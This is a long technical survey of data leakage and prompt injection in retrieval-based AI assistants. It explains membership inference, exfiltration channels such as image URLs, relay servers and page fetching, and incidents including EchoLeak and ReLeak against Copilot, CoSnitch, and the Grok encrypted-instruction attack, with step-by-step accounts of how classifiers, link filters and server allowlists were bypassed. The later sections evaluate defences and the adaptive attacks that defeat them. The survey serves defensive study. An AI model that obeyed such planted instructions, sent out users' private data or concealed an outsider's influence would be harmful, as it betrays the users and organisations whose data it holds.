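On three collections and four models, the AUC ranged from 0.757 to 0.991. With the threshold set so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of absent documents, it found between 31% and 91% of those present. Half of the test documents were in the store, which makes the test look more useful than it would be when few of the documents checked are in the store. If an attacker checks 10,000 documents and 100 are present, even at the best rate the test finds 91 of them and wrongly flags 99 others, so more than half of its positive results are false.

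Such questions usually match one document much better than any other, so *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting this pattern and hiding the document. But a harmless question about a specific document can produce the same pattern. When Nguyen and colleagues tried the detector on their own attack, it wrongly flagged up to 88% of harmless questions. A detector based on GPT-4 caught only about 6% of the attack's questions.

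### Faithfulness and leakage

Developers want answers to be faithful, meaning that the retrieved text supports them. Zhang and colleagues claim that improving faithfulness can increase leakage. They tested six models in four configurations, starting with a plain retrieval system and adding a reranker, a query rewriter and a summariser in turn. Another model judged the faithfulness of answers to ordinary questions. Configurations with higher faithfulness also leaked more under attack, with correlations of 0.83 on financial text, 0.57 on scientific text and 0.51 on medical text.

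The claim is plausible because a word-for-word copy of a passage is also faithful to it, so a model that relies closely on the text it is given and adds little of its own already comes close to reproducing it. Features that improve the search also help attackers. The query rewriter, which turns one question into several variants, raised coverage and let even poorly designed attacks retrieve a wide range of passages.

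The correlations do not establish that faithfulness causes leakage. The summariser lowered both, which would produce a correlation even if the other configurations showed none. Following instructions well may also raise a model's scores on both. A better test would vary only how closely one model keeps to its sources. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear relationship between leakage and how relevant or detailed the answers were, so an assistant can be useful without copying at length.

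The tradeoff matters less for the salary list, because an assistant that correctly states a colleague's pay in its own words discloses it as fully as one that quotes the spreadsheet.

### Checking permissions before retrieval

The most reliable way to keep a passage from a user is never to retrieve it for that user. None of the four defences in the benchmark by Zhisheng Qi and colleagues does this, because none of them depends on who is asking.

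In the example company, each file has a list of people who may open it, and the software copies that list onto every passage when it splits the file. When an employee u asks a question, the software takes her identity from the company login and ignores any claim she makes in the chat. It then finds the part of the store D that she may read:

Dᵤ = {d in D : u may read d}

The software ranks only the passages in Dᵤ and gives the model the best few.

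Suppose a junior employee asks what the head of sales earns. Without the check, the salary list is probably the best match, and only the rule in the system prompt protects it. With the check, the search excludes the list and might return a handbook page on pay bands instead, so the assistant can say only that it found no individual salaries. Rewording the question or trying 20 times doesn't help the employee, because the model never receives the figures. If the head of personnel asks the same question, the software includes the list and she gets her answer. The system prompt no longer needs a general ban on discussing salaries, which would have blocked her too.

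The check also defeats membership tests on documents the user may not read. The junior employee's answers depend only on her question, the conversation and the passages she may read, so adding the salary list to the store or removing it changes nothing she can observe.

The software should remove forbidden passages before it picks the best matches. If it first picks the three best passages from the whole store and then removes forbidden ones, the salary list may displace a useful page, and the missing result can suggest to the user that something is hidden. Checking after the model has read the passages is too late, because the answer may already contain the salary figures in another form.

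### What permission checks leave unsolved

The software can enforce only the permissions it has, so if someone saved the salary list in a folder open to all staff, the check will let every employee read it. The mistake may have done little harm while nobody knew where to look, but an assistant finds the file as soon as someone asks about pay. Similarly, if the minutes of a meeting quote salaries, anyone with permission to read the minutes can see those figures. An employee who leaves the personnel department also keeps access through the assistant until the software updates its permission lists.

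Shared indexes are another weak point. If a company loads its files through an account that can read everything and stores the passages together without their access lists, the software cannot check who may read them. Even with correct lists, text derived from several files needs its own permissions. For example, only people who may read both the salary list and the staff handbook should see a summary of the two. Saved answers need permissions too, because the software bypasses the check if it saves an answer it gave the head of personnel and reuses it when a junior employee asks the same question. Some keyword searches also weight words by how rare they are across the whole store, so documents that a user cannot read may slightly affect the ranking of those she can.

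The hardest case involves passages that are harmless on their own. Suppose all staff may read the monthly budget and the list of new employees. The budget shows that a team's pay rose from $20,000 in January to $24,500 in February, and the list shows that one person joined. If nobody else's pay changed, the new employee earns $4,500 a month. Every permission is set correctly, and the assistant may do the subtraction without being asked to look for a salary. Checking each passage individually can't prevent this. The company would need rules about combinations of facts that also cover questions asked on different days.

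As in the earlier example of the supplier's email, the check also does nothing against planted text that an authorized person's assistant reads.

### Query limits, summaries and output filters

If a business wants every customer to be able to ask about every document but nobody to copy the collection, permission checks do not help, and it needs to limit how much each permitted user can extract.

Query limits slow copying. In an extended test by Zhang and colleagues, Pirates of the RAG covered 30% of a store after 500 queries, 47% after 1,000 and 84% after 6,000. Under a limit of 50 queries a day, extracting half a store in *SNAPRAG* would have taken 5 to 20 days, or less for an attacker with several accounts. A limit gives little protection against the extraction of a single sensitive document, which may take one query, or against a five-question membership test.

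Summarising makes verbatim copying harder. The summariser in *LeakDojo* shortens the passages before the answering model reads them, which removes much of the original wording. This greatly reduced leakage but also made answers less faithful. Zhisheng Qi and colleagues instead instructed the answering model to summarise. This cut the wording that one attack recovered from 100% to 4% on a Vietnamese medical dataset, but only from 61% to 36% on a Chinese one. Coverage hardly changed, so the model still received the documents and its summaries could still contain the important facts.

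An output filter blocks answers that are too similar to the retrieved passages, but what it catches depends on how it measures similarity. Zhang and colleagues' filter uses an F1 score, which combines the share of the passage that appears in the answer with the share of the answer that comes from the passage, and blocks answers that score above 0.5. A 500-word answer that includes a complete 100-word passage scores only about 0.33, so it gets through.

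Filters can also examine the user's message. Llama Guard is a model trained to recognise unsafe content, and Prompt Guard is trained to recognise injections. The table shows how much text GEN-PIDE extracted from a store of financial text through DeepSeek V3, first with its original instruction and then with one that Zhang and colleagues disguised as a harmless task.

| Defence | Original instruction | Disguised instruction |
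|---|---:|---:|
| None | 57.5% | – |
| Llama Guard | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.1% | 47.2% |
| Language model that checks the user's intent | 0.2% | 47.8% |
| Intent check and output filter | – | 21.4% |

Llama Guard had almost no effect here, probably because it was not trained to treat a request to repeat financial text as unsafe. The checks for injection and intent looked nearly perfect until the attacker changed the wording. Adding the output filter cut leakage by more than half, so it is worth having against bulk copying. In *Silent Leaks*, a similar filter only reduced extraction by IKEA's ordinary questions from 87% to 85%, because the answers paraphrased the documents, as the assistant's developers intended.

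## How injected instructions send private data out

A user who extracts documents from the retrieval store can read them on the screen, but a supplier who has planted instructions in an email can't see the recipient's screen and needs a channel that sends the data out. Software companies have usually responded to such attacks by blocking the channel that was used, and attackers have looked for others.

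### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) describes a dangerous combination of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. The example company's assistant has all three because it reads personnel files, reads email from strangers, and displays images that the employee's browser loads from outside servers.

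A single tool can let an AI system read untrusted text, access private data and send that data out. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for AI assistants. It could read private code repositories and public issue reports, which anyone can file. It could also create pull requests (proposed changes to code), which an attacker could use to get the private material out.

An attacker can't steal private data from an assistant that has none, though planted text can still make the assistant do other damage, such as sending phishing links to the user's contacts. Few assistants have no private data, since even a chatbot with no connected files holds whatever the user has typed.

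An outsider can give the model instructions only through untrusted content, which can arrive by less obvious routes than email and web pages. In several attacks reported in 2026, the victim clicked a link that opened the assistant with the attacker's message already filled in. The model received the text as the user's own message, so a developer who had listed only documents as untrusted would have missed it.

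Even if the model obeys injected instructions, the attacker gets no private data unless the system can communicate externally, which here must include any route to the attacker. When the attacker is the user, the model can display the data on the screen. A dishonest employee could also plant text that makes the head of personnel's assistant copy salaries into a shared folder, where the employee could read them without the data leaving the company.

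Defined this broadly, all three are necessary for an outsider to steal data. They don't have to be present in the same conversation, because planted text can stay in an assistant's memory until the user mentions something valuable.

An attack on an agent with all three can still fail, because the model also has to follow the injected instruction. Willison wrote that an attacker could "easily trick" such an agent, which overstates the danger for current models that resist nearly all ordinary injections. He left the model's behaviour out of his list because nobody knew how to make a model refuse every time, and that is still true.

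### Outgoing channels

The best-known outgoing channel is an image that loads automatically. A web address names a server and a file on it, and can end with a query, which is a string of values for the server. Whoever writes the address chooses those values, and the server usually logs the addresses that browsers request.

In the earlier example of the supplier and the salary list, the model writes the image in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The chat page converts the Markdown into an image, and the browser requests it from an address ending in `salary=68000`. The supplier then reads the figure in the server's log. The server doesn't have to return a picture, so the employee may see only a broken image icon, even though the browser has already sent the figure.

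*Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend*, by veganmosfet, describes a small demonstration on a chatbot built with the open-source platform dify. One of the two PDF files in the chatbot's retrieval store contained hidden text about an image. When the user asked about a certain topic, the search returned that text, and the model wrote the image's address with the user's name in it. The browser then sent the name to an outside server when it loaded the image. The demonstration involved one model and one harmless item of data.

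The chat page in that demonstration had no Content Security Policy for images. A website uses this policy to list the servers from which the browser may load images and other material for its pages. Limiting the list to the company's own servers would have blocked the request.

An ordinary link can carry the same data, but the user has to click it. The attacker can make a click more likely by giving the link an inviting label. Some email and messaging programs fetch links automatically to show a preview, which removes the need for a click.

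Many assistants can also fetch web pages themselves. If the model requests a web address that contains a salary, the site's owner receives the salary, just as an image server would. The request comes from the assistant provider's computers, so the browser's policy does not apply to it. The provider has to limit fetching separately, as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does.

Tools that send or publish text can move far more data than a web address can. An agent might email a whole document, post a comment on a public page or invite an outsider to a calendar event with private figures in the description. But these actions are easier to control, because each is a separate tool call that software can log, block or hold until the user approves it.

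Private data can also leave through files the assistant saves and code it runs. The assistant can write a document containing a link, which another program may fetch later. Code can contact an outside server directly if its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, allows network connections.

A list of approved servers can fail to stop data leaks if one of those servers will fetch an outside address on request. The browser follows its policy by contacting the approved server, but that server then requests the attacker's address, which contains the private data. To prevent this, the company has to check what each approved server can be made to do, which is much harder than checking who owns it.

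### The chain of probabilities

For one question to the assistant, the chance of a leak is a product:

P(leak) = P(retrieved) × P(followed | retrieved) × P(channel open | followed)

The vertical bar means "given that". As an invented example, suppose the search returns the supplier's email for 30% of questions, the model follows the planted instruction 2% of the times it reads it, and the outgoing channel always works. The chance of a leak is then 0.3 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.006, or 0.6% per question. Each defence acts on one of these three probabilities.

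| Factor | Defences that lower it | Example of a change | New chance per question |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Retrieval | Limits on who may write to the store; leaving outside email out of unrelated searches; discarding suspicious documents | 0.3 to 0.03 | 0.06% |
| Following the instruction | Instruction hierarchy training; warnings in the system prompt | 0.02 to 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Open channel | Blocking outside images; limits on page fetching; approval before sending | 1 to 0 | 0% |

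Reducing any factor to zero stops the leak. The outgoing channel is often the easiest factor to eliminate because ordinary software can block it without judging what a text means. But the zero in the table requires closing every channel. If a company blocks images and leaves page fetching unrestricted, an attacker can use that instead.

Access permissions do not appear in the formula because they limit how much a successful attack can take. If the head of personnel's AI assistant can open 200 files instead of 20,000, the chance of a leak may be the same, but a leak can expose fewer files.

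As with repeated requests for a secret, how fast these small chances add up depends on whether the attempts are independent. If they are, the chance of at least one leak in 100 questions is about 45%. If instead one email in 50 is worded so that it always works and the others never do, asking 100 questions about one email raises the chance only to about 2%. If the supplier sent 50 differently worded emails and the software eventually retrieved all of them, the chance that at least one worked would be about 64%.

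### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the first well-documented case in which a single email could make a widely used AI product send out private data. Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chat history. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found the flaw and built a working demonstration. Ravia (2025) described the demonstration in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

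The attack began with Copilot retrieving an email from the researchers. They did not know which embedding model Copilot used or what the victim would ask, so they wrote a long email divided into sections on common workplace subjects, such as onboarding and leave. Each section contained the same instructions. If Copilot's software split the email into passages, each passage had its own chance of matching a question.

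To reach the model, the email had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect planted instructions. Ravia's team got past it by wording the email as a request to its human recipient, with no mention of AI. The instructions would have made some sense as office correspondence, so they contained little that the classifier could detect.

When the employee asked a question on one of those subjects, the software put the email into the context window alongside the company's own material. The planted text instructed the model to find the most sensitive information there and include it in an address. The leak could therefore include earlier messages in the chat as well as retrieved files.

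Copilot had a filter to remove links to outside sites from replies. It recognized the usual Markdown notation for links but missed a less common one. The researchers first used this gap to show an ordinary link, which the employee would have had to click. They then replaced it with an image that the browser would load automatically.

The browser still blocked images from servers that were not on the Copilot page's approved list. The researchers searched that list for a server that would fetch an outside address. One route through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, worked only if the employee accepted an invitation. A Microsoft Teams service did not require that step. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server with the data in the address.

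The email also told its recipient not to mention it in any answer, and Copilot left it out of its list of sources, so the employee had little sign that an outsider had influenced the reply.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to open the email or click anything. The attack still requires the victim to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email.

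Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May, and both made the flaw public on 11 June, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after publication, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

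Willison's June 2025 post lists 14 demonstrations of such attacks against commercial products before EchoLeak, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far when they write that the attacks had been largely theoretical until then. In a separate note, Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak added a way in that required no special action from the victim and a way past several defences at once.

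### Why several defences failed together

Microsoft screened incoming content with a classifier and restricted outgoing data with a link filter and a list of approved servers. The EchoLeak researchers got past these defences one after another, so each defence added work for them without multiplying the odds against the finished attack. Miss rates can't simply be multiplied when an attacker studies each defence and keeps whatever works. If failures were unrelated, three defences that each miss one attack in ten should together let through only one in a thousand.

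Reddy and Gujral matched eight defences to the steps of EchoLeak that each should stop. They judged that the final theft would be prevented by lists of approved addresses, a strict Content Security Policy, a controlled image server or human approval. They judged that it would not be prevented by separating outside text from trusted text, or by a rule that Copilot should answer from internal sources by default.

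The cross for the internal-sources rule in the matrix conflicts with Reddy and Gujral's statement that EchoLeak "fails by design" if email from unknown senders is never used to answer questions about internal projects. The formula supports that statement, since an email that the software never retrieves cannot cause a leak through those questions. The rule would not help an employee who asks about the email itself, which may be what the cross means. Reddy and Gujral refer to "our tests" in one sentence but say elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the matrix is a set of reasoned expectations.

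### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026 the same research team, now called Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security, disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented them as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each began with an email that the employee did not have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the software retrieved the email and the model followed the text planted in it. Microsoft's classifier stopped none of the attacks. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot accepted instructions that looked like legitimate requests but did not carry out direct commands.

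The attacks differed in how they sent the data out. The table combines details from *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) and *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026).

| What carried the data | What contacted the attacker's server | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An image in Copilot's reply | Microsoft's search engine, Bing | 15 November |
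| A link in a file that Copilot saved | Microsoft's background file processing | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot ran | Copilot's code sandbox | 17 September |

The image attack resembled EchoLeak but used Bing instead of Teams. In the file attack, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers processed the document in the background and fetched the link. In the researchers' tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. A monitor that watched only Copilot's replies would have missed the request.

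Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that the sandbox had no incoming or outgoing network traffic, but in the code attack, the researchers got code inside it to send data directly to an outside server. Microsoft raised the flaw's severity score from 7.4 to 8.6. Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, Microsoft's tools for making custom agents, offer the same kind of code execution, though Antipov reports no confirmation that the flaw affected agents made with them.

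Cato AI Labs reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft made all the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Two of the three catalogue entries were still reserved numbers when Cato published, so their severity scores were unconfirmed.

### What the first fix closed and what stayed open

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft responded to EchoLeak partly by stripping embedded images and the overlooked link notation from incoming outside content. This blocks attackers who supply a finished image for the model to copy, but the model can still compose its own image when planted text describes one in ordinary words. Copilot did this in ReLeak, again putting an image with private data in its reply.

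The list of approved image servers that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing and Teams. EchoLeak had shown that any server on the list might relay data to an outsider, which was a reason to test the others, although being listed did not prove that Bing could do this.

SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, used Bing before ReLeak did. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* describes it as a combination of prompt injection, a timing flaw in how the page displayed replies, and a request through Bing. Microsoft scored its severity at 6.5 because the victim had to click a link, according to The Next Web. Microsoft patched SearchLeak that month, but within weeks Cato AI Labs reported a similar route through Bing. The patch may have dealt with the click or the timing flaw and left the Bing relay in place, or the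 researchers may have found a different way to use the relay.

Copilot had also gained abilities since 2025, such as writing files and running code. These are useful to employees, but each gave the researchers another way to try to send data out. Fixing a known channel does not reduce the overall risk much if new features keep adding others.

Cato AI Labs concluded that "too little progress has been made". This is fair in one respect, because an outsider's email could still reach the model and direct it. It is harder to judge whether Copilot had become more resistant to planted text. The researchers used AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt, so Copilot evidently refused some of them. A comparison would need the number of attempts behind each success in 2025 and in 2026, because Copilot could have become much harder to manipulate and still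 have failed against a team that kept trying.

Demonstrations are also limited as evidence of harm. A working demonstration shows that an attack was possible under test conditions, often with an email that researchers had revised until it worked. It doesn't show how often a criminal's first email would succeed or whether anyone tried. Cato AI Labs knew of no affected customers, but researchers who find a vulnerability usually cannot inspect other companies' traffic. Microsoft is more able to check, although a request from one of its own services may appear normal in its records. The absence of known victims is therefore some evidence against widespread attacks, but only weak evidence against a few careful ones.

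The companies that find these flaws have a commercial interest in them. Cato and Varonis sell products meant to stop this kind of theft, and Ravia's report recommends Aim's own protection. This is a reason for caution about phrases such as "complete compromise", though not for doubting a flaw that Microsoft acknowledged and repaired.

### CoSnitch and the page-fetching feature

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The victim clicked a link that opened Copilot and immediately ran the attacker's message. Copilot then searched accounts the victim had connected, such as Gmail or Google Drive, and put what it found in the address of a web page. When Copilot's page-fetching feature requested that page, it sent the data to the attacker.

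An attacker can use an assistant's ordinary ability to fetch pages both to deliver instructions and to send private data out. When a user asks for a summary of a page, fetching it brings untrusted text into the context window. Every fetch also sends out an address, which can contain private data. A company that thinks of fetching only as a way of reading will overlook this second risk.

Varonis also found that a malicious page could write instructions into Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary. The instructions stayed there even after the user changed passwords. Varonis says the three flaws together made CoSnitch possible, but by its own account the link and the page-fetching feature were enough to steal data. The memory flaw gave attackers a separate, longer-lasting way to influence later conversations.

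Varonis reported the problem in December 2025, and the fix came on 18 August 2026. Microsoft's advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.8, describes it as fully mitigated and records no exploitation. It also credits a Microsoft employee and another researcher, so Varonis was probably not the only one to find the flaw.

### Encrypted instructions in Grok

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports an attack in which a web page contained encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. When a user asked Grok, xAI's assistant, to summarize the page, Grok decrypted the instructions by running code in its sandbox. It then followed them and sent the user's chat history to an outside server. Adversa AI reported the attack to xAI in June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August.

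A filter that reads incoming text cannot find an instruction in properly encrypted material. To catch this attack, it would have to flag requests to decrypt something, and some of those requests are harmless. Adversa AI recommends restricting tool calls that use content derived from a web page. This later check could block the outgoing request regardless of how the instructions were hidden.

Adversa AI attributes the attack's success to the model treating the output of its own code as more trustworthy than a web page. This would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models follow text more readily when it resembles their own reasoning. But Grok was already following an instruction from the page when it decrypted the text, so the attack could instead have worked because a model that has begun to follow a page's instructions tends to continue. Testing the same instructions in plain and encrypted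 form, with the filters turned off, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Atlassian Rovo after web search was off

Varonis also reported RovoBlast, an attack on Rovo, the assistant from the business software company Atlassian. A single click on a link could make Rovo leak data. Rovo can have access to Atlassian's Jira and Confluence, as well as Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Slack. A retrieval tool in Rovo still worked with web search disabled.

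Turning off web search may not stop an assistant from contacting outside sites, because searching the web and retrieving a given address can be separate tools, and a setting for one may not affect the other. A more reliable check than the setting's name is to turn the setting off, ask the assistant to retrieve a page from a server the company controls, and look for the request in that server's log.

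## Separating untrusted text from instructions inside the model

The chance of a leak depends partly on how often the model follows planted instructions it reads. Developers try to make this less frequent by marking untrusted text, screening it, or training the model to treat it as data. These methods could also prevent harm that doesn't involve sending data out, such as deleting files. Most of them seemed nearly perfect in their inventors' tests but failed against attackers who adapted to them.

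### Delimiters and warnings

The simplest method changes the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. The software puts a symbol before and after each outside document, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything between the symbols.

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested this at Microsoft on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. With no defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the planted instruction in about 60% of the documents. A warning alone made almost no difference to that rate, but a warning with delimiters cut it by about half.

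Hines and colleagues recommend against delimiters because more effective methods are also easy to implement. They also warn that an attacker who learns the symbols can put a false end marker in the document. Reserved tokens prevent that forgery, but the model can still follow an instruction that it has correctly identified as inside the markers. Prompt sandwiching, another prompting method, repeats the user's request after the document so that the request comes last in the model's input.

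### Spotlighting

Hines and colleagues use the term "spotlighting" for a family of methods that includes delimiters and two stronger techniques, datamarking and encoding. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a special character, so that "The invoice is due" becomes `The^invoice^is^due`, and the system prompt explains the marking. A false end marker no longer helps the attacker, because the software marks the text after it too. Encoding converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which the model must decode as it reads.

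When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized documents, datamarking reduced the attack success rate from about 50% to 3.1%. When the models answered questions about documents, the rate with datamarking was 8.0% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0% on GPT-4. Datamarking did not measurably lower performance on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered the attack success rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo further, to 0% for summarization and 1.8% for question answering, but the model often decoded the text incorrectly and performed worse on ordinary tasks. GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

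Hines and colleagues attribute the improvement to a continuous signal of where the text came from, but Google's experience suggests a less encouraging explanation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a variant that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body, which worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted text. If datamarking works the same way, it only makes the model worse at reading the commands, without teaching it to treat marked text as data, and an attacker could look for commands that survive the marking. This explanation may not fully apply to datamarking, which leaves words whole, whereas Google's variant cuts through them.

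### Detectors

A detector is a separate model that screens each document before the assistant reads it. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on both harmless text and known attacks. The classifier scores each document, and the software withholds any that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless documents. Google sells a proprietary detector, Model Armor.

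*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two other detectors that look for changes in a model's behaviour. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the document that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the document has probably diverted it. MELON runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a request to summarize the tool outputs. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON flags the call as coming from the documents rather than the user.

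### Training on structured inputs and preferences

StruQ, published in 2024, changes the assistant's own model. Its training examples put a legitimate instruction and some data between separate delimiters, with a second instruction planted in the data. Let x be the whole input and y_w the response to the legitimate instruction. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize

−log p(y_w | x),

which raises the probability of the right response.

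In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that this objective can make the right response more likely without making the model much less likely to obey the planted instruction, because a language model can produce countless responses. A classifier with only two categories avoids this problem, since raising the probability of one lowers the other. SecAlign therefore adds y_l, the response to the planted instruction, and trains the model to prefer y_w to y_l. Nobody has to label the responses by hand, because the position of each instruction determines which response is right.

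*Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a later version, does this with a standard method called direct preference optimization. Its loss is

−log σ( β [ log(p(y_w|x) / p₀(y_w|x)) − log(p(y_l|x) / p₀(y_l|x)) ] ).

Here p comes from the model in training and p₀ from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to differences from the copy.

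Suppose a user asks whether an email is a complaint, and the email contains a planted question about the capital of France. The right response is "No" and the wrong one is "Paris". Before training, the model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, and the preference loss with β = 1 is 0.69. Training then raises the probability of "No" to 0.6. StruQ's loss is then 0.51 regardless of the probability of "Paris". The preference loss is 0.29 if the probability of "Paris" has fallen to 0.4, and 0.08 if it has fallen to 0.1, so training on this loss also lowers the probability of the wrong response.

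Chen and colleagues trained on two simple kinds of injection and tested on harder ones. Handwritten attacks never succeeded. Attacks optimized by a program with full access to the model mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, whereas one such attack had succeeded against StruQ more than half the time. *Meta-SecAlign* refines this training by varying where the planted instruction appears, since a model could otherwise learn to ignore the end of every document. It also uses the original model's own responses as training examples, which avoids teaching an unrelated change of style. The finished model runs as fast as the original.

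### ASIDE

A language model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "delete" has the same embedding in a system prompt as in a stranger's email, and the model must infer the word's role from context. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives the two cases different embeddings. The surrounding software labels each token as instruction or data according to its source, and the model rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees.

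The rotation turns each pair of numbers (a, b) in an embedding into (−b, a). If "delete" has the embedding (3, 1, 2, 5) when it is an instruction, it has the embedding (−1, 3, −5, 2) when it is data. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers. The two vectors have the same length, and they are at right angles since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 + 2 × (−5) + 5 × 2 = 0. The rotation adds no trainable parameters to the model, and an attacker cannot undo it by typing different text. Like datamarking, it marks every token, but it leaves the words intact.

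Zverev and colleagues added the rotation to six open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions that included no attacks. On one set of indirect injections, average attack success was 4.9%, compared with 14.7% for the same models fine-tuned with delimiters and an explanatory prompt. On another set, derived from StruQ, the reduction was proportionally smaller, from 45.6% to 28.1%. The models remained about as good at ordinary tasks.

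A probe like the one Ye and colleagues used to study roles could separate instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly as early as the first layer. The model also used this difference, since injections succeeded almost twice as often when Zverev and colleagues gave the planted instructions unrotated embeddings and changed nothing else. But some injections still succeeded with the rotation in place, so a model can follow text even when its hidden states clearly mark that text as data. These tests used fixed sets of attacks and single exchanges with one instruction and one piece of data. An agent that repeatedly reads and acts would be a harder case.

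### AgentDojo

Researchers have tested many defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work in an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Each security case combines a user task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks who is attending an event, and planted text in the calendar entry tries to make the agent email a stranger. Programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The three resulting measures are the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed during one, and the attack success rate.

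AgentDojo's built-in attacks are fixed templates. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks no longer worked on leading models by mid-2025, so a low success rate for the templates is weak evidence that a defence works. AgentDojo's tasks and checking programs are still useful because researchers can replace the templates with stronger attacks.

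### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations reported attacks on 12 published defences. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

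Three of the defences rely on prompting: spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO, which optimizes a protective prompt. Three rely on training: StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers. Four are filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a secret the attacker is not supposed to know. RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, so 10 of the 12 results concern prompt injection.

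The researchers used four types of attack. Gradient attacks use the model's internals to calculate which token changes would help the attack. Reinforcement-learning attacks train a separate model to break the defence. In search attacks, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts so far, and the program keeps the best of the new versions. The fourth type was attacks by people, more than 500 of whom took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

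The table shows results on AgentDojo. The attack success rate here is the share of scenarios in which the attacker achieved their goal. The search attack was tested on a subset of 80 scenarios, and it counts as successful in a scenario if it found at least one text that worked within 800 attempts. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search attack | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
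|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it stopped the agent from completing almost half the ordinary tasks it could otherwise do. Many successful injections presented the attacker's goal as a step the user's task required. A detector that flagged every such sentence would block much normal office correspondence.

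Defenses that rely on training did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, mostly by imitating a system prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model let through 5% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the search attacks. Its training did slow the search, with a median of 37 attempts before the first success, compared with 14 for an undefended Llama model of the same size. Nasr and colleagues say that Meta-SecAlign provides "essentially no protection" against adaptive attackers. That is fair if an attacker can make 37 attempts unnoticed, but somewhat harsh otherwise.

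Attacks on MELON can succeed more often when the attacking model has information about how the defence works. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without this information and in 95% with it. In the second case, the attacking model wrote text that had one effect during the user's task and another during a summary, so the two runs that MELON compares no longer matched.

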